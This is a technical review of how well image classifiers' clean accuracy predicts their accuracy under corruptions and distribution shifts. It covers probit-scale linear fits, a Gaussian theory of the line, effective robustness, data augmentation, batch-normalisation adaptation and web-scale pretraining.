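| Slope × 0.363 | 0.305 | 0.105 |
| New model's predicted probit | 1.147 | 0.105 |
| New model's predicted accuracy | 87.4% | 54.2% |

The same five-point gain in clean accuracy comes with a gain of 7.4 points in fog and 4.2 points under noise. The drop from clean to corrupted accuracy shrinks from 10 points to 7.6 in fog and grows from 40 points to 40.8 under noise. Corrupted accuracy can therefore gain more percentage points than clean accuracy even when the slope in probits is below 1.

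The prediction also depends on the scale. In plain percentages, the slope for fog is 0.91, so the same starting point gives a prediction of 80 + 0.91 × 5, or 84.6%, almost three points below the probit prediction. Both lines have an R-squared of 0.99 over the whole range, so only measurements on accurate models could show which scale predicts better at high accuracy.

Predictions based on a single known model will all be too high if that model lies above the line. Fitting a line to several models avoids this, provided the new model had the same kind of training. Pretraining on other data, covered in the next section, can put a model on a different line.

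### A Gaussian model of the line

Older theory doesn't explain why the points should form a line. Its usual results bound the difference between the two accuracies using a distance between the two distributions. Such a bound makes corrupted accuracy predictable only when it almost equals clean accuracy. On foggy images, clean accuracy still predicts corrupted accuracy even though the two clearly differ.

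Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which this happens. An "image" x is a list of d numbers and its label y is +1 or -1, each with probability one half. The images of each class form a round Gaussian cloud:

x given y has the distribution N(yμ, σ²I)

Here μ is the centre of the positive class, -μ is the centre of the negative class, σ is the spread, and I is the identity matrix, which makes the spread the same in every direction. The shift changes the centre and the spread to

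μ′ = αμ + βΔ and σ′ = γσ

The number α scales the distance between the classes, γ changes the spread, and β is the size of a shift in the direction Δ, a random unit vector. The linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the d numbers, with weights θ, and predicts the class from the sign of the sum.

Write acc for the classifier's accuracy before the shift and acc′ for its accuracy afterwards. Theorem 1 of the paper states that, if Δ is independent of θ, then with probability at least 1 - δ

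|Φ⁻¹(acc′) - (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc)| ≤ (β/(γσ)) √(2 ln(2/δ)/d)

Clean and corrupted accuracy lie near a straight line with slope α/γ on the probit scale, and the possible distance from the line shrinks as d grows.

The proof uses the fact that a weighted sum of a Gaussian vector's coordinates is Gaussian. The probit of clean accuracy is therefore exactly θ·μ/(‖θ‖σ), where θ·μ is an inner product and ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Replacing μ and σ with their shifted values multiplies this by α/γ and adds (β/(γσ)) × (θ·Δ/‖θ‖). The last factor is the overlap between the classifier's direction and the direction of the push. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one, so the overlap is typically about 1/√d and the added term is small.

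The paper's simulation uses d = 100,000, σ = 0.032, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1. For a classifier with 95% clean accuracy, the line predicts 87.5% after the shift. With δ = 0.05, the theorem allows an error of 0.14 in probits, or a range of 84.5% to 90.1%. With d = 3,072, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, and the other constants unchanged, it would allow an error of 0.77, far too large to explain the tight linear fit for fog. The constants are not estimates for real images, but the comparison suggests that the theorem is better read as an illustration than as an explanation of the measured fits. Nearest neighbours and random forests followed the same line in the simulation, although the theorem does not cover them.

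The argument about right angles requires Δ to be independent of θ. If someone who knows θ chooses Δ, the overlap can be as large as 1. Miller and colleagues simulated an adversary who chose a shift of length only 0.03 directed against one particular classifier. With the constants above, that lowers the classifier's probit by 0.47, and a model with 95% clean accuracy falls to about 75% instead of 87.5%. Dependence can also help a model. The weights of a classifier trained on foggy pictures already reflect the shift, and the theorem does not guarantee that such a classifier stays on the line.

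### Why noise can break the line

In the theorem, the cloud of images has the same spread in every direction. Real images do not. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so photographs vary a great deal in broad patches of light and dark and much less in fine detail. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records the spread in each direction. White noise, the kind that CIFAR-10-C uses for Gaussian noise, adds the same variance s² in all directions and turns Σ into Σ + s²I. The squared ratio of a classifier's clean probit to its noisy probit is then

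1 + s²‖θ‖²/(θ·Σθ)

This ratio depends on θ unless Σ is a multiple of I. Two classifiers with the same clean accuracy can therefore lose very different amounts of accuracy on corrupted images.

In the paper's simulation of this case, the variance is 1/2 in 490 directions and 1/200 in the other ten. Suppose two classifiers both have 95% clean accuracy, but one uses a direction with the large variance and the other a direction with the small variance. White noise with variance 1/8 multiplies the first variance by 1.25 and the second by 26. The probit of accuracy falls from 1.645 to 1.47 for the first classifier and to 0.32 for the second, so their accuracies under noise are 92.9% and 62.7%. If the noise instead had the same shape as the data, with a quarter of the variance in each direction, both would score 92.9%. In the simulation, the linear models that performed best under white noise were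 those trained with a stronger penalty on ‖θ‖², as the formula suggests.

Miller and colleagues tested this prediction on real images. They corrupted CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images and a similar magnitude to the white noise, and tested the same collection of models on both kinds of noise. The slope rose from 0.29 with white noise to 0.50 with matched noise, and R-squared rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

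That is good evidence that the shape of the noise matters, since the models, the images and the approximate strength stayed the same. It does not show that a change in covariance generally decides whether a line appears. Blur and fog must also change the covariance of the images, since one removes fine detail and the other overlays a cloud, yet defocus blur and fog have close fits. ImageNet-C is even harder to reconcile with the theory. Its Gaussian noise is also white and its photographs are also smooth, so the theory predicts a poor fit, but the R-squared is 0.85. Matched noise also looks different from white noise, with soft blotches instead of grain, and the networks may respond to that in ways the linear model doesn't capture. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot predict which real shifts will produce a line, so a tester has to measure the fit for each corruption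 type.

### Camelyon17 and the quality of the clean test

The worst failure in the study was on Camelyon17-WILDS, where the shift is a change of hospital rather than an artificial corruption. Models classify small patches of lymph node tissue by whether they contain a tumour. The training and "clean" test patches come from the same 30 slides at three hospitals, while the shifted test patches come from ten slides at another hospital, where the staining and imaging differ. Among models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. R-squared was 0.40.

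To look for the cause, Miller and colleagues trained each model ten times and averaged the results. This left R-squared at 0.39, so chance differences between training runs are not the main reason. Stopping training early, when accuracy peaked on validation patches from the familiar hospitals, raised it to 0.77. So did random colour changes during training, designed to imitate differences in staining, and averaging ten such runs raised it further to 0.95. But the colour changes also left all the models with high clean accuracy, so it is unclear whether weaker models would have followed the same line.

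Another possible cause is the similarity of the test patches. Thousands of patches from ten slides contain much less independent information than thousands of unrelated patches would. To imitate this, the team made 10,000 test images by altering copies of a few photographs of aeroplanes and cats. R-squared between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 accuracy was 0.66 with one original photograph per class and 0.94 with 500. Testing on ten thousand frames from one foggy afternoon could easily cause the same problem.

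The clean test can also weaken the fit, because a score that partly rewards memorizing the training pictures is a poor predictor of accuracy elsewhere. The wildlife dataset iWildCam consists of photographs from automatic cameras, which often shoot in bursts. An early version split each camera's pictures at random between training and testing, so near-identical frames ended up in both sets. A later version split them by date. For networks trained from scratch, R-squared was 0.65 with the random split and 0.77 with the split by date. For networks first trained on ImageNet, it was 0.38 and 0.97. Performance was measured by macro F1, which weights rare and common species equally, and some training settings also differed between the versions.

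### Later tests of the relation

The exceptions remained two years later, when *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) listed Camelyon17, iWildCam and Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C among the shifts with the weakest correlations. It reports that the correlation becomes stronger when a network adapts to the test images as they arrive. The paper applies the same idea to agreement between models, which a later section covers.

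*CNS-Bench* (2025) tested image classifiers on changes of gradually increasing strength. Larger models lost less accuracy, and the paper concludes that this was because of their higher clean accuracy, not their larger number of parameters. It bases this on a partial correlation, which measures how size and shifted accuracy are related after removing the part that clean accuracy explains. This agrees with the 2021 finding that changing a model's size moves it along the line.

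Other recent results suggest that a line fitted to one group of models may not fit another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared many measures of quality for image classifiers and found that the rank correlations between them depended on which models it included. Accuracy and shape bias, the tendency to classify by outline more than by texture, were strongly correlated among convolutional networks but only weakly among transformers, a newer type of network. Shape bias could well affect how accurately a model classifies noisy images, though this result doesn't test accuracy on corrupted images.

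*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark with 14 visual corruptions, on which robustness and accuracy were weakly correlated for vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. How much this conflicts with the earlier fitted lines depends on how robustness is defined. As the comparison of AlexNet with ResNet-50 showed, a score based on the drop in accuracy can be unrelated to clean accuracy even when corrupted accuracy closely follows clean accuracy.

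Outside image corruption, *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied provenance shift, in which the mix of labels from each data source changes. Accuracy on the worst-served group before the shift did not predict worst-group accuracy after it, but accuracy after the shift varied linearly with the shift's strength. The paper suggests that practitioners run a stress test at several strengths and fit that line for their own model. A similar test could use severity levels of blur or fog, although the provenance result does not show that the relation would be linear for those corruptions.

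A high R-squared can also come from including models that have failed completely. Models whose answers don't depend on the image, like the program that always answers "frog", cluster at the low end of the plot, where they pull the fitted line towards themselves and widen the range of accuracies. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which studies tabular data, discusses this kind of collapse together with spurious prediction of performance under shift. It plots macro F1 beside accuracy because accuracy can miss failures on imbalanced classes.

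### Candidates with nearly equal clean accuracy

Most of the models in the 2021 study are not realistic alternatives to each other, as with ridge regression on pixels and a modern network. A realistic shortlist might contain five networks with clean accuracies of 94%, 94.5%, 95%, 95.5% and 96%. As the first section showed, R-squared is lower over such a narrow range even if the errors stay the same size.

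To estimate the effect on the order of the five, suppose that the models used to fit a line are spread evenly, in probits, from 10% to 95% clean accuracy. Their clean probits then have a standard deviation of 0.845. The slope for fog is 0.84, so the line accounts for a standard deviation of 0.71 in the corrupted probits. With an R-squared of 0.99, the residuals make up 1% of the variance, so their standard deviation is 0.071, or about 1.5 percentage points near 87% accuracy.

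The five candidates' clean accuracies span only 0.196 probits, so the line predicts a gap in fog accuracy of 0.165 probits between the best and the worst, and about 0.04 between neighbours. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, the difference between two models' residuals has a standard deviation of 0.071 × √2, or 0.10, and the line will put two neighbours in the wrong order about one time in three. The table repeats the calculation for frost and Gaussian noise, with the slopes and R-squared values for all CIFAR-10 models.

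| | Fog | Frost | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared, all models | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Standard deviation of residuals, in probits | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Expected R-squared, five candidates | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Chance that the 94% model beats the 96% model | 5% | 26% | 44% |
| Expected Kendall's tau, five candidates | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

For fog, clean accuracy is still useful on this shortlist, at least for ruling out the weakest candidate. For frost, despite an R-squared of 0.94, there is a one-in-four chance that the model with the lowest clean accuracy would outperform the model with the highest. For Gaussian noise, choosing by clean accuracy is close to choosing at random.

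The assumption that residuals are equally large everywhere is doubtful. The fits for networks alone provide a rough check because they cover a narrower range. As the calculation implies, R-squared is lower for these fits, falling from 0.94 to 0.74 for frost and from 0.97 to 0.83 for defocus blur. But if the networks are spread evenly between 80% and 95%, the residuals for frost are 0.09 instead of 0.15, and the chance of a reversal between the 94% and 96% models falls from 26% to 16%. The exact chances of reversal depend on details like these. The calculation also treats the clean scores as exact, although half a point is only a little more than twice the standard error of a single score on 10,000 images.

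Miller and colleagues propose a strict version of the relation for some shifts, conjecturing that the line predicts accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 to within one percentage point for standard models trained only on CIFAR-10. They make no such claim for corrupted images. Even with errors of up to one point, two models could swap ranks if their predicted accuracies were less than two points apart.

Among the seven ImageNet networks, for example, VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar clean accuracies, 69.0% and 69.8%, but their average corrupted accuracies differ by about seven points. The line fitted to the seven networks predicts 29.1% and 30.0%, while the measured values are 26.2% and 33.1%.

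## Models with equal clean accuracy and unequal corrupted accuracy

Two networks can be equally accurate on clean images and still differ by several points on corrupted ones. *ODF-Net* (Patel, Kaphle and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard ResNet-18 with a smaller network that replaces the ResNet's last stage with a branch of fixed edge filters. Both were trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images. The ResNet-18 scores 86.3% on clean images and the smaller network 86.4%, but their average accuracies over 15 corruption types at five severities are 70.2% and 76.0%. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because the standard deviations over three training runs are 1.2 and 0.2 points.

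### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure for such differences. They fit a line to standard models and define a model's effective robustness as its distance from that line:

effective robustness = acc′ - β(acc)

Here acc is the model's clean accuracy, acc′ is its accuracy after the shift, and β(acc) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. The paper's example of a model with positive effective robustness is NoisyStudent, which trained on 300 million extra images. On a re-collected ImageNet test set, the line predicts a drop of 8.6 points, but the model loses 7.5, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points.

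For the edge-filter network, the ResNet-18 can replace the line as the baseline. The two networks' clean accuracies differ by only 0.13 points, so the slope hardly matters. Miller and colleagues found slopes from 0.02 to 0.96 in probits on CIFAR-10-C, and any of them gives a predicted corrupted accuracy between 70.2% and 70.4%. The edge-filter network's effective robustness is therefore 5.6 to 5.8 points, but because the baseline is a single model, anything unusual about the ResNet-18 also affects this estimate.

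A change to a model can raise its effective robustness while lowering both accuracies, as random guessing did in the previous section. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy of the changed model minus that of the original. They consider a change useful only if both effective and relative robustness are positive. The ResNet-50 version of the edge-filter network meets this condition. Its clean accuracy is 1.5 points lower than that of a standard ResNet-50, and its corrupted accuracy is 5.8 points higher.

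Neither number is enough to identify the best model to use. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports a clean accuracy of 96.3% for a Wide ResNet trained without any special measures. On the 13 corruption types that both papers tested, this network averages 78.2% and the smaller edge-filter network averages 76.1%. Someone who needs accuracy on corrupted images and can run the larger network should prefer the Wide ResNet, even though there is no basis for calling it effectively robust.

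### The choice of baseline models

Effective robustness depends on which models define the line. ResNet-50, one of the seven ImageNet networks from the earlier sections, gets 39.0% of the corrupted images right. A line fitted to the other six networks predicts 36.1%, so ResNet-50's effective robustness is +2.9 points. A line through AlexNet and ResNet-18 alone predicts 40.5%, which changes the value to -1.5 points. Two models are too few for a serious baseline, but the example shows that a claim of two or three points means little without a list of the baseline models.

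Whether a model falls above or below the line can also depend on the scale. In the fog example of the previous section, the probit prediction was almost three points higher than the prediction in plain percentages, so a model that scored between them would be below the probit line and above the percentage line.

Taori and colleagues used 78 baseline models, all trained only on ImageNet and without measures against distribution shift. These models are a sensible reference for other models trained on ImageNet, but harder to justify as one for CLIP. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) fitted separate lines to 33 CLIP models and 33 other ImageNet models. Under Gaussian noise, the slope in probits was 0.80 for the CLIP models and 1.73 for the others. A single line through all 66 had a slope of 1.49, which describes neither group well.

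CLIP was trained on captioned web images, so even the clean ImageNet test images come from a different source than its training data. If this difference lowers its accuracy on them, its clean score understates its ability, and it will appear above the line even if corruption affects it as much as it affects other models.

Architecture can also shift the line. In the same study, three types of CIFAR-10 network lay on a common line under some corruptions and on separate lines under others. The older designs, which lack a ResNet's shortcut connections, had higher effective robustness under several corruptions that affect fine detail. These differences shrank when all the networks trained on altered images (data augmentation).

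### Augmentation and the frequencies in an image

Data augmentation is the most common way to make a model's corrupted accuracy differ from what its clean accuracy predicts. Its effects vary sharply by corruption type, and Yin and colleagues explain much of the variation with the Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves. Low-frequency waves, which repeat only a few times across the image, carry its broad patches of light and dark, while high-frequency waves carry fine texture and sharp edges.

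Subtracting the clean image from the corrupted one and taking the Fourier transform of the difference shows which frequencies each corruption changes. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it is strongest relative to the photograph at high ones. Most blurs remove or alter high frequencies, while fog and changes in contrast act mainly on low ones.

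A classifier can use either low-frequency or high-frequency information. Networks trained and tested on ImageNet images reduced to soft blobs of colour, with only the low frequencies left, reached more than 30% accuracy. Networks trained and tested on only the high frequencies reached 50%, although those images look almost blank to a person. Ordinary training does not favour the information that is more likely to survive corruption.

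Training with noise makes the fine detail unreliable, so the network learns to depend more on the broad patches. This should improve accuracy on corruptions of fine detail and reduce it on fog and contrast. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for four versions of the same Wide ResNet. The second was trained with Gaussian noise, the third has a filter that removes high frequencies before the image enters the network, and the fourth was trained with AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image changes that its developers tuned for clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed brightness and contrast changes from the mixture because the benchmark includes them.

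| Images | Ordinary training | Noise in training | High frequencies removed | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 60.0% | 85.6% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 76.2% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.7% | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 91.6% | 70.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
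| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
| Average of 15 types | 77.3% | 82.9% | 83.0% | 86.1% |

The noise-trained network is 2.6 points less accurate than the ordinary network on clean images but 5.6 points more accurate on corrupted ones, so ranking the two by clean accuracy gives the wrong order for corrupted images. The 5.6-point gain is an average that includes a gain of 25 points under shot noise and a loss of 25 under contrast. The size of the advantage also depends on the score used. When Yin and colleagues computed mCE with the ordinary network as the baseline in place of AlexNet, the noise-trained network scored 98, barely better than the baseline's 100. Because mCE divides a network's errors by the baseline's, it gives a large weight to losses under fog and contrast, where the ordinary network makes few errors and the noise-trained network makes more than twice as many.

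AutoAugment raises clean accuracy by 0.7 points and average corrupted accuracy by 8.9 points. Based on the slopes for CIFAR-10-C, the higher clean accuracy would account for at most about 2.5 points of the corrupted gain, so at least 6 points are effective robustness relative to the ordinary network.

Yin and colleagues tested their explanation by adding noise from chosen frequency bands to the test images. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one when the noise was in the lowest band, but the noise-trained network did far better with high-frequency noise. A filter and a training method that both reduce the use of fine detail produced similar trade-offs. These results are good evidence for the high-frequency part of the explanation.

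The frequency explanation is weaker for low frequencies. Training on noise with the same frequency profile as fog reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 90.9% in the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the thickest, though it should have helped if exposure to a frequency band taught a network to cope with it. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but not the low frequencies, where most of a photograph's content is. Another possibility is that the noise does not look like fog, since it matches fog's average strength at each frequency but not its cloudlike shape. Blur does not fit the explanation neatly either, because noise training helps greatly with glass blur but slightly lowers accuracy on defocus and motion blur.

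### Similarity between the augmentation and the test

In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained the network on all the benchmark's corruptions except the one being tested. Accuracy under impulse noise rose from 54.3% to 90.2%, probably because the training set still included other types of noise. Accuracy under fog, which isn't very similar to any of the other corruptions, rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%.

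Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, turned this kind of resemblance into a number. They apply an image change to a sample of pictures, pass the changed and unchanged pictures through a trained network, and average the difference in its last hidden layer. The result is a list of numbers, f(t), which describes the change t. Their measure, the minimal sample distance, is

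distance = min over a in A of ‖f(a) - average of f(c)‖

where A is a large random sample of the changes that an augmentation method can produce, and the average is over random versions of the corruption c. The minimum means that one close match is enough, however rare. They chose it after training networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur. Error under impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it, so the average distance between the mixture and the corruption would have been a poor guide.

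They then took nine simple image changes, five geometric and four of colour, and trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C, but the measure failed for brightness. Some of the matches are not obvious from the names. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something like motion blur, so a method that never uses blur can still prepare a network for it.

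If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that resemble the benchmark less. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten most different from ImageNet-C in their feature space, including plasma-like noise, sparkles and a checkerboard of blanked squares. They set the strengths so that a network with default training would make about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. The table shows accuracy gains over that network in percentage points, calculated from their error rates for ResNet-50.

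| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (pictures repainted in other styles) | 5.7 | 1.9 | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 | 13% |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 | 60% |
| ANT | 9.3 | 3.8 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 11.5 | 6.7 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 | 55% |

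Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform almost equally on the standard benchmark, but AugMix's gain is nearly five times Patch Gaussian's on the new one. The new corruptions do not appear to be harder in general, since five models whose robustness comes from something other than augmentation showed no consistent loss on the new set, and three did better.

Most of Patch Gaussian's gain on ImageNet-C therefore seems to come from training on images that resemble the test corruptions. For AugMix and DeepAugment, more than half of the gain remains, and that part can more reasonably be called robustness. These results also depend on which ten corruptions were chosen. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be at most 0.2 points better than default training.

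Training on similar corruptions can still help if the operator knows what damage to expect. But a high average on ImageNet-C does not mean that a network trained on noise will do well in sleet. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding out some dissimilar corruption types for a final test, as developers do with images. The four extra types in the original benchmark do not serve this purpose well because they closely resemble the other fifteen.

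### Clean accuracy within one training method

A developer who has already chosen an augmentation method only needs to choose among networks trained with it. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues provide evidence on this narrower problem. They trained three types of CIFAR-10 network with no augmentation, with AugMix and with Gaussian noise, and pruned them by several methods, removing between 50% and 95% of their parameters. They then fitted a line for each network type. The table gives the average R-squared between clean and corrupted accuracy.

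| Corruption | No augmentation | AugMix | Gaussian noise in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Defocus blur | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Pixelation | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Impulse noise | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.94 |

Without augmentation, the average slope for Gaussian noise was -1.11, so networks that did better on clean images tended to do worse on noisy ones. When all the networks had trained with noise, clean accuracy closely predicted noisy accuracy. It also closely predicted accuracy under defocus blur when all the networks had trained with AugMix. Clean accuracy seems to predict best when every candidate's training has prepared it for the corruption, and fitting one line to networks with mixed training can hide this. These are pruned networks of three designs, so the exact values may not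 apply to a typical shortlist.

### Replacing batch-normalisation statistics

Corrupted accuracy can also change after training. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract each internal feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. During training, these statistics come from the current batch of images. Afterwards, the network uses stored values from the training set. Noise or fog shifts the features, so the stored values no longer match them and later layers receive inputs on the wrong scale.

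*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) replaced the stored batch normalization statistics with ones computed from the corrupted test images. The procedure needs no labels and leaves the learned weights unchanged. On ImageNet-C, it lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2 and raised its average accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. This 11.5-point gain is about as large as the gain from training with DeepAugment.

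The full gain requires a good estimate of the new statistics. With only a few images, Schneider and colleagues mix old and new values:

mean used = (N × training mean + n × test mean) / (N + n)

The variance follows the same rule. n is the number of test images, and N sets how much weight the training statistics keep. With N = 16, a single test image has a weight of 1/17, which was enough to lower mCE to 71.4. With N = 0, the network needed about eight images to beat its unadapted score and between 16 and 32 to come close to its final score. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reported a similar result in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, where a ResNet-50's corrupted accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.7%.

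Adaptation improved all 25 ImageNet networks that Schneider and colleagues took from a standard software library, typically by about 10 points of mCE. It can also change which network is best. On ImageNet-C, ANT is more accurate than AugMix without adaptation (50.4% against 48.3%) but less accurate with it (58.0% against 59.8%). A published score on corrupted images is therefore a poor basis for choosing a network that will adapt in use, unless the test included adaptation.

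The gains also differ by corruption type. In *Test-time Correlation Alignment* (2025), the same adaptation raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy at severity 5 from 18.2% to 32.1%. Accuracy in fog doubled, from 24.0% to 48.4%, but accuracy under defocus blur fell from 17.9% to 15.2%. In both this test and Schneider and colleagues', all the images in a batch had the same corruption at the same severity. Such batches could come from a camera in a long snowstorm, but no single set of statistics would fit the photographs that a service receives from thousands of different phones.

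### Whether adaptation restores the line

*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that adaptation can also make corrupted accuracy easier to predict. For Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10-C, R-squared between clean and corrupted accuracy rose from below 0.4 across ordinary networks to 0.99 when the networks used statistics from the test images. The networks also adapted during the clean test, so the clean scores used for prediction are not the ones a developer would normally have.

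The paper connects this result to Miller and colleagues' Gaussian model, in which the line is exact if a shift changes only the scale of the class centres and of the spread. To test this on real networks, the paper took features from the last layer before the classifier and compared their class centres and covariances on clean and noisy images by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. Adaptation raised the similarity from 0.69 to 0.99 for the centres and from 0.75 to 0.97 for the covariances. The changes in scale implied a slope of about 0.75, and the fitted slope was 0.76. White noise changes the shape of the data in pixel space, but after adaptation its effect on the features is close to a simple change of scale.

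Adaptation can restore the linear relationship between clean and corrupted accuracy without raising corrupted accuracy to the clean level. Under shot noise on ImageNet-C, the accuracies of adapted networks lay close to a line, but the networks still scored about 40 percentage points lower than on clean images.

The result also depends on the network having batch normalisation. Under Gaussian noise, the R-squared between clean and corrupted accuracy was 0.29 for networks without any normalisation layers and 0.56 for those with layer normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each image. Neither kind of network has stored statistics to replace, so the usual method can't be applied. A method that adapted only the final classifier reached 0.80. Transformers generally use layer normalisation, and the study's method strengthened their linear trends less consistently.

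The restored line can help choose the settings of an adaptation method. The study did this for TENT, which also adjusts the normalisation layers to make the network's predictions more confident. On average, picking the setting with the best clean accuracy gave a corrupted accuracy within 0.4 points of the best available on CIFAR-10-C and within about 4 points on ImageNet-C. The worst case was the learning rate on ImageNet-C, where very small rates left the networks off the line and the rate chosen by clean accuracy gave a corrupted accuracy 9.7 points below the best available.

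### Pretraining and web-scale data

Adaptation did not help some networks pretrained on a much larger collection of images. Schneider and colleagues tested ResNeXt-101 with and without pretraining on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Adaptation lowered the mCE of the network trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. With Instagram pretraining, the mCE barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and that of a larger pretrained version rose from 45.7 to 47.3. Pretraining seems to have already removed the problem that adaptation solves.

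Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for a property that would explain why some pretrained models are robust. Each wave in an image has an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position), and phase carries most of what a person needs to recognise the object. The researchers kept one image's phases, replaced its amplitudes with those of a second image over 100 steps, and recorded the first step at which the model changed its answer. A late change means that the model is insensitive to amplitudes, much as people are.

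The table uses R-squared to compare how well this number and clean accuracy predict accuracy on ImageNet-C. The other models are 28 standard ImageNet networks and five specially trained to resist corruption.

| Corruption | Clean accuracy, CLIP models | Clean accuracy, other models | Step of first change, CLIP models | Step of first change, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
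| Defocus blur | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The amplitude test predicts better than clean accuracy in every row, though only slightly for defocus blur on the non-CLIP models. It needs no corrupted images, so it could help someone choose a model in advance. But the 33 CLIP models are mixtures of pretrained and fine-tuned versions of three networks, so they are far from independent. A related measure, based on how much the model's output fluctuates along the path, had an R-squared of at least 0.90 for the CLIP models and at most 0.14 for the others. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without augmentation, even the step of first change did no better than clean accuracy under Gaussian noise, with an R-squared of 0.23 for both. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues concluded that no single measure was best everywhere.

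In *LAION-C*, Li and colleagues argue for a simpler explanation of web-scale models' success, which is that the models were trained on similarly corrupted images. They searched LAION, a large web collection, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar pictures. They also measured the distance between image collections with FID, which compares the averages and covariances of features from a trained network. LAION's distance was about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from their new benchmark, which uses six artificial distortions such as mosaics of other pictures and bent vertical strips. Finally, they tested 58 models on versions of both benchmarks with 16 broad classes. Scores leveled off on ImageNet-C but varied widely on the new benchmark.

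The first kind of evidence is convincing on its own terms, since blurred and compressed photographs are common on the web. The third is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues set the strengths of the new distortions so that either people or a standard transformer could only guess at the top level, and a test designed to run from easy to impossible will spread out the models' scores. An FID of 40 is also hard to interpret without knowing the distance between LAION and clean ImageNet pictures, which may account for part of it.

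Mintun and colleagues' results provide a partial check. One of the five models they tested that did not rely on augmentation was a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram images. Its error was 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on the dissimilar corruptions, while a default ResNet-50 had 58.1% and 57.7%. The advantage fell only from 20.0 to 18.5 points. Some of it must come from the larger network, and the web may contain sparkles and checkerboards too. Still, the advantage would probably have fallen more if it came only from familiarity with the corruption types in ImageNet-C. Familiarity probably explains part of the robustness of web-scale models. Training the same model on a collection without damaged pictures could measure how much, but none of these studies did so.

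### Vision-language models

Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models that answer questions about pictures. They used 849 multiple-choice questions and 19 corruption types at five severities. They describe clean capability and robustness as separate signals. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest clean accuracy (66.7%) and the largest drop under corruption (11.5 points), while Falcon2 had the smallest drop (4.0 points) with a clean accuracy of 44.1%.

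Their figures nevertheless show a close relation between clean and corrupted accuracy. Across the 13 models, the correlation calculated from their results is 0.99, and Kendall's tau is 0.92, with only three of 78 pairs of models ranked differently on clean and corrupted images. Qwen2.5-VL, which lost the most, is still the most accurate on corrupted images, at 55.2%. The correlation between clean accuracy and the drop is 0.88, so more accurate models tend to lose more. As with AlexNet and ResNet-50, the less accurate models have fewer correct answers to lose. The correlation between clean accuracy and the share of it that survives corruption is -0.58.

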